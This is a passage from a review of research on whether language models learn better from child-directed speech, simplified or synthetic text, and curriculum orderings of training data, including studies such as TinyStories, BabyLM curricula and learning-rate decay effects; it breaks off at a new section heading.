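Child-directed speech might help more with meaning than with grammar. A 2021 study by You and colleagues argued that it is especially suited to learning what verbs mean. According to Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, the study used Word2Vec, a simple model that represents each word by the words around it and has no access to grammar. The model was better at distinguishing causative verbs, such as "break", from other verbs when trained on child-directed speech than when trained on adults' speech or writing. You and colleagues concluded that a child could learn something about verbs from neighbouring words before knowing much grammar, but they tested only 32 verbs.

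Padovani and colleagues used a much larger test in the 2026 study. They trained next-word models on 10 million tokens each of child-directed speech, adult conversation, general written English and Wikipedia. The models had to choose the right verb for a sentence, such as "sit" rather than "try" in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool." They also trained models on copies of each corpus with the words in each sentence shuffled. If child-directed speech lets a learner work out verbs without grammar, shuffling should lower scores less for models trained on it than for models trained on the other text.

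Shuffling lowered the child-directed model's accuracy by 13.0 points, from 92.9%. The drop was 14.2 points for the Wikipedia model and 16.2 points for the model trained on general written English. But the model trained on adult conversation lost about as much as the child-directed one, so the slight advantage seems to come from conversation in general rather than from the way adults talk to children.

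That result also matters for the studies of grammar. Most of them compare CHILDES with Wikipedia, which, unlike CHILDES, is both written and meant for adults. An advantage from training on CHILDES, such as the one on questions, might be just as large with transcripts of adult conversation.

In a second kind of altered corpus, Padovani and colleagues kept the word order but replaced many of the words around the verb. This hurt performance less than shuffling did in all four corpora, although in child-directed speech it changed only about 10% of the words. They also found that models learned verbs before agreement. After one pass through the child-directed text, accuracy was almost 80% on verbs but below 60% on FIT-CLAMS, the agreement test. In the models trained on written text, accuracy on agreement caught up with accuracy on verbs much sooner.

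Gelderloos and colleagues (2020) used recordings instead of transcripts, training models to connect the recordings with their meaning without first dividing the sound into words. According to a summary by Padovani and colleagues, child-directed speech seemed to help early in training, but models trained on speech to adults generalised better in the end.

### Test, language or model

Bazin and colleagues compared scores from several studies and found no consistent effect of child-directed speech. However, they mistakenly list the next-word models of Padovani and colleagues as scoring 61% on Zorro with either corpus. Those are the BLiMP scores, and the CHILDES model was seven points ahead on Zorro. They also include a result from *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, which tested models on constructions that figure in that argument. A model trained on 10 million words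 of child-like text scored 65%, compared with 49% for Wikipedia. Only about 40% of the child-like text was child-directed speech, so other parts of the mixture may have helped.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that models and children probably learn differently. If models learned as children do, realistic input should improve their scores, but it has no clear effect. They may be right, but the argument assumes that the wording of child-directed speech helps children with grammar, which Kempe and colleagues found that few researchers had tested. Bazin and colleagues reply that children's input is at least all speech, so the share of speech in a corpus ought to matter. But no child has learned language from encyclopedia articles alone, so a learner just like a child might do equally well on them.

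Whether language models learn more from child-directed speech depends mostly on the test. Child-directed speech helps with questions and short completions, while Wikipedia usually helps with agreement and tasks about written passages. The better corpus tends to be the one that contains more of what the test requires. The exception is that the web model failed on web frames. Its training text matched the test but may have been too hard to imitate after so little training.

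There is less evidence that the language matters. Padovani and colleagues found that models trained on Wikipedia did better on grammatical agreement than models trained on child-directed speech in English, French and German, by 11 to 16 points for next-word models. Binyamin and Sulem found the reverse in both English and French, so the results differ by study rather than by language.

That disagreement more likely comes from the model and its settings. CHILDES's seven-point lead on Zorro disappeared when Padovani and colleagues switched from next-word to masked models, and its lead on CLAMS has appeared mainly with settings chosen for child-directed speech. A fairer experiment would tune the settings separately for each corpus and include adult conversation alongside Wikipedia.

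## Does simplifying the text help a small model?

CHILDES and Wikipedia differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changed a model's score. Researchers have more control when they produce simple text themselves, by having a language model write it with a small vocabulary, deleting the difficult sentences from ordinary text, or rewriting ordinary text in plainer words. Small models trained on such text can do surprisingly well, though mainly on material that resembles it. It is much less certain whether these models benefit from the features that make text easy for a child.

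### TinyStories

In early 2023, models with around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English. Eldan and Li (2023) asked in *TinyStories* whether English was too hard for such models or whether their training text covered too many subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a huge number of facts as well as the language.

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three-year-old would understand. When simply asked for a story, the models produced very repetitive results, even on settings that make their output more random. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a random verb, noun and adjective from the list, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". They also asked for randomly chosen features, such as dialogue or a bad ending.

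Models with 1 to 35 million parameters learned to continue new stories, and the larger ones could follow a plot. In one test, a girl called Lucy is stuck after her ladder falls, and a park ranger calls out to her. In the 1-million-parameter model's ending, Lucy offers to help the ranger, while in the 28-million-parameter model's ending, the ranger lifts her down. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the endings out of 10. The smaller model's ending got 2 for consistency and 6 for grammar, and the larger model's got 9 for both.

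Some of the small models also did better than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, when prompted with the openings of children's stories. This comparison favoured the small models because GPT-2 XL had trained on general web text. TinyStories showed that a tiny model can write coherent English within a narrow range, but not which property of the stories made this possible.

### Filtering out difficult words

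In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) listed about 21,000 words from transcripts of child-directed speech. They then searched human-written text from Wikipedia, books and web pages for sentences and passages that used only those words. This gave them about 1.1 billion tokens for training small masked-word models. They trained the models further on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. For ten model designs, they also trained a version on unfiltered text.

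All ten models trained on unfiltered text scored 3% to 20% lower than their counterparts trained on filtered text on GLUE examples that used only the listed words. On the full GLUE, unfiltered training was better for only three of the ten designs, and by about 2% at most. Limiting the vocabulary therefore did these very small models little harm on ordinary text, and often helped.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary uses up a small model's parameters, but this doesn't explain the result. The models trained on unfiltered text had the same internal layers as the others, and their larger vocabularies added parameters to the total. Vocabulary size is still useful to consider when designing a small model, because a model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 200 numbers for each, the embeddings take up 10 million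 parameters. With 20,000 tokens they take up 4 million, so a 10-million-parameter model has 6 million left for everything else.

In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained next-word models on text filtered in almost the same way. They trained their largest model, with 165 million parameters, on 22 billion tokens of filtered text. They then tested it on eight tasks without further training and compared it with Pythia, a family of public models trained on far more text without this filter.

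| Model | Ordinary tests | Tests using only the listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text, 165 million parameters | 56% | 64% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 57% | 54% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 61% | 62% |
| Guessing | 45% | 45% |

On the simply worded tests, the model outscored one six times its size, but its lead came entirely from two of the eight tasks. On BLiMP, the grammar test, it scored 76% even with the simple wording, compared with 80% for the smaller Pythia model. On the ordinary tests, it lost its advantage over the smaller Pythia model. Giving it worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

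What the models learned seems to have transferred less well to ordinary text here than in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Deshpande and colleagues trained their models further on the ordinary GLUE tasks, so the models had a chance to learn some of the missing words.

### Rewriting the same content

Filtering by vocabulary also changes what the text is about. Books supplied 52% of Muckatira and colleagues' filtered corpus, and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, kept the content roughly constant by having a language model simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages, one paragraph at a time. This cut the number of different words from 5.2 million to 2.8 million. They trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on the original and simplified versions.

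After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the models did about equally well with either version. Without further training, models trained on the simplified text did better on tests of linguistic knowledge, while those trained on the original did better on world knowledge and on keeping track of the things a passage mentions. Simplifying the wording can apparently help a model with grammar but weaken other abilities. However, the rewriting made the text both easier to read and more predictable, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped.

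### Readability or predictability?

Text can be simple because people find it easy to read, or because the same word sequences keep recurring. These don't always go together, as in a stack of insurance contracts, which is repetitive but hard to read. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, built training corpora to separate the two kinds of simplicity.

They first recreated TinyStories with an openly available model, Llama 3.1 8B, and called the result LlamaTales-Jr. For a second corpus, LlamaTales-GRE, they changed the prompt to ask for stories for college-educated adults. They replaced the children's words with words like "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral" from vocabulary for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. They kept the prompt's structure and the mix of story features the same. For ordinary text they used web pages from FineWeb-Edu. Each corpus had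 about a billion tokens.

One of their checks on readability was the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Their main measure was a score from a larger language model, which correlated better with human ratings than the formula did (0.74 versus 0.49). The same model scored coherence, or how logically a passage fits together. They measured variety by counting the different sequences of one to eight tokens in 100 million tokens of each corpus.

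| | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Readability score | 92.6 | 92.7 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Coherence score | 90.1 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |
| Variety of token sequences | Low | Low | Low | High |

LlamaTales-GRE is the important case because it is about as hard to read as the web text but much less varied. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models with up to 33 million parameters on each corpus for ten passes. Each model then continued 1,000 passages, and the larger model scored the continuations.

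The 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-GRE continued passages from that corpus about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B, which is some 2,000 times its size. Models trained on the children's stories did similarly well on children's stories, while small models trained on web text struggled. After one pass, the model trained on the adult stories scored above 85 for coherence, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and needed more passes to reach a high score.

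To compare the corpora fairly, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of each model's output by that of its training text:

$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{coherence of output}}{\text{coherence of training text}}$$

The ratio was close to 1 for the synthetic corpora and much lower for ordinary web text. It fell as the number of different three-token sequences rose, so the researchers attribute the difference to predictability rather than readability.

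There is strong evidence that a small model doesn't need child-level text to write coherently, but the evidence that predictability matters is weaker. The synthetic and ordinary corpora differ in more than variety. Language models wrote all the synthetic text from templates, in tidy and complete passages, while web pages are messier and cover far more subjects. Varying the repetition within synthetic text alone would be a better test. The adult stories were also more coherent than the children's stories, which could partly explain why models learned faster from them at first.

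### Fluent sooner, general rules later?

Padovani and colleagues suspected that repetition lets a model memorise instead of forming general rules. They reasoned that a model forms such rules because it has limited room to store what it has seen. If a corpus contains 10 nouns and 10 verbs, a model could memorise all 100 combinations. With 1,000 of each, there are a million combinations, and it takes far less room to store whether each of the 2,000 words is singular or plural, along with one rule of agreement.

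Their suspicion is compatible with Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's results, because the two teams measured different things. A model can continue a familiar kind of story by recombining stock phrases, but it needs a more general rule to get agreement right with rare words. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick checked for copying and found many short token sequences in the models' output that were absent from the training text. That rules out simple copying, but a model can also produce a new sequence by putting a different noun into a familiar frame. Their models' coherence also dropped sharply on passages from other corpora, even when a model trained on the adult stories had to continue a children's story.

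Repetition may therefore help a model produce fluent text sooner but delay its learning of abstract rules. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found a similar pattern: their CHILDES model completed sentences well early in training but ended up behind the web-text model on minimal pairs. A varied vocabulary can't be enough by itself, because their corpus of short web sentences had the most different words and produced some of the lowest grammar scores. Velasco and Roque found that halving the number of different words improved linguistic knowledge, which counts against the simple view that a smaller vocabulary hinders the learning of rules. Their simplified corpus was still enormous, though, and perhaps too varied for the model to memorise.

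A better experiment would use one language model to write four corpora of equal length and coherence: repetitive and varied stories for children, and repetitive and varied stories for adults. The varied children's corpus could start from the stories in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which use simple language but more diverse grammar than TinyStories. The experimenters would then train a small model on each corpus and test it throughout training on story completion and on agreement between nouns and verbs that never occurred together in its training text.

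| Hypothesis | Story completion | Agreement in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Readability helps | Children's stories give better results | Children's stories give better results |
| Repetition helps fluency | Repetitive stories give better results early on | No clear prediction |
| Repetition weakens general rules | No clear prediction | Varied stories give better results |

If the last two hypotheses are both right, models trained on the repetitive corpora would score higher on completion and lower on agreement than models trained on the less repetitive ones, whatever the reading level. Training them longer would show whether repetition only delays learning the agreement rule or prevents it.

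### Are synthetic conversations a fair substitute?

Synthetic text gives experimenters this kind of control, but it can stand in for caregivers' speech only if the two are similar. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compares real conversations with those in TinyDialogues, which GPT-4 wrote for children of different ages. The table shows the share of utterances that were fragments (no verb phrase) and the share that were complex (at least two verb phrases).

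| Conversations | Fragments | Complex utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Real, children up to 3 | 46.0% | 8.9% |
| Synthetic, age 2 | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| Real, children over 3 | 39.3% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic, age 5 | 5.0% | 66.2% |
| Real, between adults | 38.1% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic, age 15 | 1.2% | 83.1% |

The synthetic speakers also took longer turns, made fewer grammatical mistakes and kept more closely to what the other speaker had just said. Their variety of vocabulary was much closer to that of real speech, so a researcher who checked only the type/token ratio could easily have missed the other differences.

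Some of the gap may come from how the text is divided. Bunzeck and Padovani split the synthetic conversations by speaker, so one utterance may contain several sentences, while CHILDES transcripts normally put each utterance on its own line. Two short sentences in one turn could then count as a complex utterance. That would exaggerate the difference in complexity, but it wouldn't explain why the synthetic speakers make so few mistakes.

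A good score from a model trained on TinyDialogues is therefore evidence that tidy, simple dialogue is good training text, but only weak evidence about the way caregivers talk. Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that such models may do well on grammar tests because their training text has so many complete and complex sentences. Comparisons between ages have the same problem, since the synthetic conversations become more like written prose as the imagined child gets older.

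Better synthetic conversations may be possible. In a pilot study, Bunzeck and Padovani trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on a small sample of real CHILDES conversations. Of the utterances it then generated, 39.4% were fragments and 8.6% were complex, both close to the real figures for young children. The researchers have not yet established whether the generated conversations make sense from one turn to the next or are useful as training text.

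## Does the order of the training text matter?

Caregivers use longer and more complex sentences as a child grows, so sorting transcripts by the child's age gives a curriculum that runs from simpler to more complex language. In the most direct test so far, a model trained on the transcripts in that order did not beat one trained on the same transcripts shuffled. Some other orders have helped models learn faster, though few of them resemble the order in which children hear language. Developers of large models now tend to train on their best text last.

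### Child-directed speech in order of age

Feng and colleagues first asked how good CHILDES is as training text, leaving order aside. They compared it with four other corpora, each of about 29 million words, and tested the models on Zorro and on word similarity. The word similarity test compares a model's internal representations of words with people's ratings of how alike the words are, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

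Feng and colleagues created one of the corpora, TinyDialogues, for the study by asking GPT-4 for conversations centred on a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15, with about 7 million words for each age. To keep the conversations varied, they specified in each request a type of conversation (such as a story or an argument), the other people present, and a noun, verb and adjective that a child of that age would know. The average utterance grew from 8 words at age 2 to 20 at age 15.

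| Corpus | Zorro, GPT-2 | Word similarity, GPT-2 | Zorro, RoBERTa | Word similarity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |
| OpenSubtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |

With GPT-2, the mixture of sources scored highest on grammar, and CHILDES scored well below every other corpus on word similarity. With RoBERTa, TinyDialogues scored 16 points higher than the next-best corpus on Zorro. Some of that advantage may come from formatting, because each TinyDialogues conversation was a separate training example, while the software cut the other corpora into fixed-length blocks.

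Feng and colleagues then reordered the conversations in CHILDES, which records each child's age almost to the day. Models usually make many passes over a small corpus, so a model trained in age order would return to the youngest children's conversations at the start of every pass. To avoid this, the researchers divided the conversations into five blocks by age and trained the model for ten passes on each block before moving to the next. They did the same with the four ages in TinyDialogues. The table shows GPT-2's scores on Zorro, averaged over three training runs.

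| Corpus | Youngest first | Oldest first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 75.6% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.2% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

Among the models trained on CHILDES, those that saw the text in the order a child experiences it, youngest first, scored lowest on Zorro, two points below those trained oldest first. That gap is about twice its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance with three runs of each order. Feng and colleagues report the differences on Zorro as statistically significant, but their test compared answers to individual sentences and so took little account of how much scores vary between training runs. On word similarity, the three orders scored 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19.

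Following the children's ages more closely didn't help either. When Feng and colleagues divided CHILDES into blocks in age order, average scores on Zorro fell from 73.4% with three blocks to 72.1% with five and 70.1% with ten. These figures come from single training runs, and the lower scores may reflect overfitting, since the model makes repeated passes over narrower blocks.

The experiment has some limits as a test of a child's curriculum. About 90% of CHILDES is speech to children aged two to five, so it leaves out most of infancy and the school years. RoBERTa scored close to chance in every order, so the results apply only to GPT-2. The learning rate also fell steadily during training. If it fell linearly to zero over the run, the first of the five blocks got 36% of the total learning rate and the last, which held the most complex speech in the age order, got only 4%.

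Some evidence suggests that a developmental order can help with other kinds of data. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Sheybani and colleagues, who trained vision models on video recorded from infants' point of view. Models that started with the youngest infants' video performed better in the end than models trained in the reverse order.

### The order of neighbouring sentences

The order of sentences within a conversation might matter even if the order of whole conversations makes little difference. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances inside each CHILDES conversation, GPT-2's score on Zorro fell from 78.3% to 77.3% and RoBERTa's from 58.4% to 56.0%. Both models also did worse on word similarity, where the effect was clearer. Shuffling the utterances inside TinyDialogues conversations made almost no difference to GPT-2.

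Utterances in CHILDES average fewer than four words, compared with 13 in TinyDialogues, so a model trained on CHILDES depends more on neighbouring utterances to work out word meanings. For example, "Put it in there" is much more informative after "Here's the box for your teddy". The one-point drop on Zorro is harder to explain, because Zorro tests sentences one at a time, and it could be due to chance.

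Caregivers also often repeat one message in slightly different words over neighbouring sentences, as in "Where's your shoe? Can you find your shoe? Go and find it." In 1996, Küntay and Slobin called such a run a "variation set". Comparing the sentences could help a learner notice that "your shoe" is a unit, because it stays together while the words around it change.

*Exploring the Effect of Variation Sets on Language Model Training Efficiency* (Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the evidence from human learners. Hoff-Ginsberg argued in 1986 that slightly varied repetitions, known as variation sets, give children clues about sentence structure. In an experiment by Onnis and colleagues, adults learning an artificial language were better at dividing its sentences into parts when the sentences came in variation sets. The experiment is better evidence that variation sets cause an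 improvement, but it tested only adults.

Haga and colleagues tested whether variation sets also help GPT-2. They took 10 million words of CHILDES and shuffled the sentences to break up the natural variation sets. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of the text with artificial sets, each made by having a version of GPT-4o rephrase a caregiver's sentence several times. For each mixture, they trained one model with the sets intact and another with the same sentences shuffled.

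They also presented the sets in two ways. In one, all the sentences in a set formed a single training sequence, so the model could use the earlier sentences to predict the later ones. In the other, the sentences went into successive batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates, so the model adjusted its weights after each version of the sentence. The table gives some of the BLiMP scores after three passes.

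| Share of variation sets | One sequence, intact | One sequence, shuffled | Successive batches, intact | Successive batches, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.8% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| 40% | 58.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 60.0% |
| 100% | 57.8% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 61.1% |

Putting a whole variation set in one sequence clearly hurt the model's grammar. One likely reason is that the model could predict many words by copying them from the previous sentence, without relying on grammar. Spreading the sets over successive batches avoided this harm, but the benefit was tiny. The largest advantage from keeping the sets intact this way was 0.6 points. The two conditions differed by almost as much, 0.4 points on average over all the tests, even when the text had no variation sets to keep intact.

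Haga and colleagues expected variation sets to matter more in a single pass, since a child hears each sentence only once, but the results didn't support this. Their artificial sets may imitate real ones poorly, because they use complete sentences while caregivers often use fragments. Adding more sets also left room for fewer different sentences. The experiment gives little reason to put the sentences of a set next to each other, but because of these limitations it doesn't show that variation sets are useless to a model.

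### Curricula in the BabyLM Challenge

Ordering the text has been the most popular idea in the BabyLM Challenge. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) reports that 13 of the 31 teams in the first contest tried some kind of curriculum. Some teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for another model to predict. Others sorted whole sources from easy to hard, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most attempts produced no consistent improvement.

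Contest results are weak evidence about the order of training text, because teams often change several things at once. CLIMB, a paper by Martinez and colleagues, offers a more convincing negative result because it compared many kinds of curriculum with carefully matched ordinary training. None of the curricula improved scores across the range of tests, and the contest's organisers gave the paper an award for negative results.

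Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the model's architecture or its training task. One winner learned to restore hidden parts of its training text. Another used a mixture of experts, a model of several smaller networks that handle different inputs. A third focused its training on the words that were hardest for it to predict.

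One successful model, GPT-BERT, started small in a sense. It won the 2024 contest, and no entry in the main track beat it in 2025. The 2025 version trained on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its steps, then on sequences of 256 and finally 512. This resembles the growing memory in Elman's simulations. But short sequences also take less computation, and we can't tell from the contest scores whether lengthening them improved the model.

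This record has some exceptions. In the first contest, the team that won a track with looser rules trained its model on one source at a time, but shuffled the order of the sources on every pass, so its success can't come from moving from easy text to hard. The team had also created extra training examples by combining passages in new ways.

Salhan and colleagues (2024) trained small models on age-ordered child-directed speech in several languages. They also changed the kinds of words the model had to predict at each stage, following theories about the order in which children acquire grammatical categories. Some of these curricula beat ordinary training. This suggests that a curriculum may work better when it suits the language, but the gain can't be attributed to text order alone.

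### Sorting by influence

Curricula could be failing because text that is hard for a person isn't necessarily hard for a model. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, therefore let a model supply the ranking. They first trained a model for ten passes in random order and saved a copy after each pass. For every document, they then calculated the gradient, or the direction of its pull on the weights. A document's influence is the average agreement between its gradient and those of all the documents in the corpus:

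$$\text{influence}(z) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{z' \in D} \cos(g_z, g_{z'})$$

Here $D$ is the corpus and $g_z$ is the gradient of document $z$. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If a document's gradient points the same way as those of half the corpus and is at right angles to the rest, its influence is 0.5. Typical documents score higher than unusual ones.

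Schoenegger and colleagues used these scores to order the text for new models. They trained 84 models, covering two designs, three corpora and 14 orders. On the standard 10-million-word BabyLM corpus, a RoBERTa model trained in random order averaged 46.6% across a range of language tests. Another, trained on documents ordered from low to high influence, with extra weight for those whose influence lasted over several passes, averaged 55.3%. The largest gain on any corpus was 12.4 points for RoBERTa and 4.6 for Llama.

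These large gains probably don't come from a progression in difficulty. The 12.4-point gain came from a version that discarded the least influential half of the documents on each pass and shuffled the rest, so it came from choosing text rather than ordering it. Sorting documents from high influence to low worked about as well as sorting them from low to high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help because it puts similar documents in the same batch.

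The comparison with random order also has weaknesses. RoBERTa did poorly when trained on randomly ordered text, scoring about 7 points below Llama on the standard corpus, so it had more room to improve. Several Llama models, including the random-order models on two of the three corpora, had a higher error on new text at the end of training than at the start. Gains over a poorly trained baseline may not hold when the baseline is trained well.

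An influence-based order is also very different from the order in which a child hears language. The model goes through the whole corpus on every pass, and the share of child-directed speech hardly changes during training. The ranking also requires another model that has already trained on the whole corpus, and nothing comparable determines what a child hears first.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tried a more childlike order, starting with CHILDES and moving through conversation, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia to books. This order raised RoBERTa's average on the standard corpus by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the best influence-based method. It is the strongest result for a childlike order in any of these studies, but it comes from a single model. Across all the corpora and both designs, orders that moved from one kind of text to the next did worse overall than orders that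 covered the whole corpus on each pass.

### Ordering 300 billion tokens

Large models usually train on most of their text only once, so each passage has one place in the order. Elgaar and Amiri studied this case with Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only their order.

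They compared random order with three others. One sorted samples by the average age at which people learn their words, and another by how common the words are. The third used a measure of how varied the verbs are:

$$\text{verb variation} = \frac{\text{number of different verbs}}{\sqrt{\text{number of verbs}}}$$

A sample with 100 verbs scores 5 if 50 of them are different and 8 if 80 are. Each order ran from low scores to high, so the word-frequency order put samples with rare words first. Much of the text with low frequency scores is code, which is repetitive and easy for a model to predict, so this order may suit a curriculum even though it seems backwards. Samples with higher scores on any of the three measures tended to have higher prediction error.

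The order of the text had mixed effects on grammar. Ordering by verb variation raised accuracy on one type of BLiMP question by about 9 points on average, with the largest gains in the three smallest models and none at 410 million parameters. Starting with rare words lowered accuracy on another type by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri selected these examples because the differences were large, and BLiMP has so many question types that some large differences are likely to appear by chance.

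The clearer benefit of sorting was stability late in training. A language model's final layer turns its internal state into a probability for each token. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order eventually caused this layer's activity to become concentrated in a few directions, and prediction error began to rise again. The sorted orders largely avoided this. At 60 billion tokens the orders still gave similar results, so shorter experiments would not have shown the effect.

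This benefit may have little practical value. The smallest model was trained on 300 billion tokens, more than 21,000 per parameter, and a developer would normally choose a bigger model long before that point. At 410 million parameters, the differences had nearly vanished. Elgaar and Amiri also trained billion-parameter models on text in random order and text ordered by verb variation, and again found only small differences.

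For most of training, a 31-million-parameter model trained on the verb-variation order in reverse had lower average accuracy on eight tests than one trained on the original order. The reversed order also lacked the original's late advantage over random order. Direction seems to matter here, unlike in the experiment with influence.

It is still unclear why the order matters, because sorting by vocabulary also sorts by source. The frequency order put a lot of code and technical questions early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Reversing the order also reverses the sources, so this control can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting the samples within each source and keeping the mixture of sources constant. If the benefit remained, it would be much better evidence for a curriculum.

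They also examined whether changing the order of the text changes the stages a model goes through as it learns. They recorded 14 measurements of the weights during training and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a series of measurements into a few underlying states. Using five states, they found the same sequence of phases for every text order, with only the time spent in each phase changing. The analysis used their smallest models and is too coarse to detect a change in how a model learns a particular grammatical rule, but it gives no sign that starting with easy text leads a model through fundamentally different stages.

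### Learning faster or learning more

The best evidence that easy-to-hard order can help larger models comes from Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, mostly with 500 million parameters and on 10 billion tokens of web text. They ordered the text by six measures, including its length, how varied its vocabulary was and how much it could be compressed. For some models, they kept strictly to this order. For others, they sampled text at random from ten difficulty groups in turn, or repeated the easy-to-hard sequence ten times.

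With most of the strict orders, models were ahead of those trained on text in random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, and then the gap narrowed. With the more successful measures and schedules, models matched the best score from random order in 18% to 42% fewer steps. By the end, most were level with random order or slightly ahead, so the order mainly affected how fast the models learned.

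If training on easy-to-hard text stops early, the model has trained only on the easier part of the corpus, so the ordering has also changed the choice of text. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues took the text that some curriculum models had used up to the point where they performed best, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models did better than models given ordinary random training but did not match the curriculum models. The curriculum's advantage came partly from the choice of text and partly from its order.

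The most lasting gains came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 10 billion tokens of ordered text, then on another 10 billion in random order. The best of these models finished 3.5% ahead of one trained in random order throughout. The gain was similar, about 3.1%, when they extended training to 100 billion tokens. These models may have learned more, not just faster, although an even longer run could close the gap.

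Not every measure of difficulty worked. When Zhang and colleagues ordered the text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it, scores rose quickly and then fell. Garbled web pages are hard to predict, as complex writing is, so this order put them last. The text at the end of training evidently affects scores too.

### Saving the best text for last

Developers of large models pay close attention to the end of training. Elgaar and Amiri note that Meta changed the mixture of text while training Llama 3. The OLMo 2 team split training into a long first stage and a shorter "mid-training" stage with a larger share of high-quality sources. Olmo 3 keeps both stages and adds a third for long documents.

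One reason to save excellent text for late in training is that it is scarce. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 100 billion tokens of excellent text. If the two are mixed evenly, the excellent text makes up about 1% of each batch. If the developer saves it for the final 200 billion tokens of training, it can make up half of each of those batches without any extra repetition.

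What a model learns from later text is also less likely to be overwritten, because less training follows it. As in the worked example of a learner with a single weight, the last examples have the most influence when the learning rate stays constant. A model that ends its training on careful explanations should keep more of what it learned from them than one that sees them earlier and then trains on trillions of tokens of miscellaneous web pages.

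But the learning rate usually doesn't stay constant. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the last fraction $f$ of the text gets only $f^2$ of the total learning rate:

$$\frac{\int_{1-f}^{1} (1-t)\,dt}{\int_{0}^{1} (1-t)\,dt} = f^2$$

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero during training, the first tenth of the text gets 19% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth gets 1%. A developer who saves the best text for the end may therefore be giving it to a model that has almost stopped changing. This calculation exaggerates the loss, since little training follows to undo the last small updates, but the order of the text and the learning rate still need to be chosen together.

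In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted training text from low quality to high. With a constant learning rate, the sorted text produced clearly better models than shuffled text, but most of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training, as it usually does. They recovered the advantage by lowering the rate less steeply, and by averaging the weights of the last few saved copies of the model instead of lowering the rate.

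Their finding may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, which would have let their models make full use of the harder text at the end. Feng and colleagues let it fall, which would have weakened the effect of speech to older children. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so only a direct comparison could confirm this explanation.

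Putting the best text last is nearly the reverse of how caregivers talk to children, since they simplify most at the start, when the child understands least. A developer can begin with trillions of tokens of mixed web text because the model learns common words and short-range patterns from almost any text, as Rohde and Plaut argued for much smaller networks. Low-quality text at the start does little lasting harm if plenty of better text follows.

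The two approaches can be compatible because a text's quality is separate from its difficulty. Text can be easy and good, like a well-written picture book, or hard and bad, like a garbled web page. A developer could start with simple text, as in Zhang and colleagues' warm-up, and save the best textbooks for the end.

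## Can the choice of text decide which rule a model generalises?

Putting easy text first mostly changes how fast a model learns, but the choice of text may also affect which rule it learns. Researchers using small artificial languages have shown that the choice of training sentences can decide the rule. The evidence from natural text, including child-directed speech, is weaker and partly contradictory.

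### Training on sentences that fit two rules

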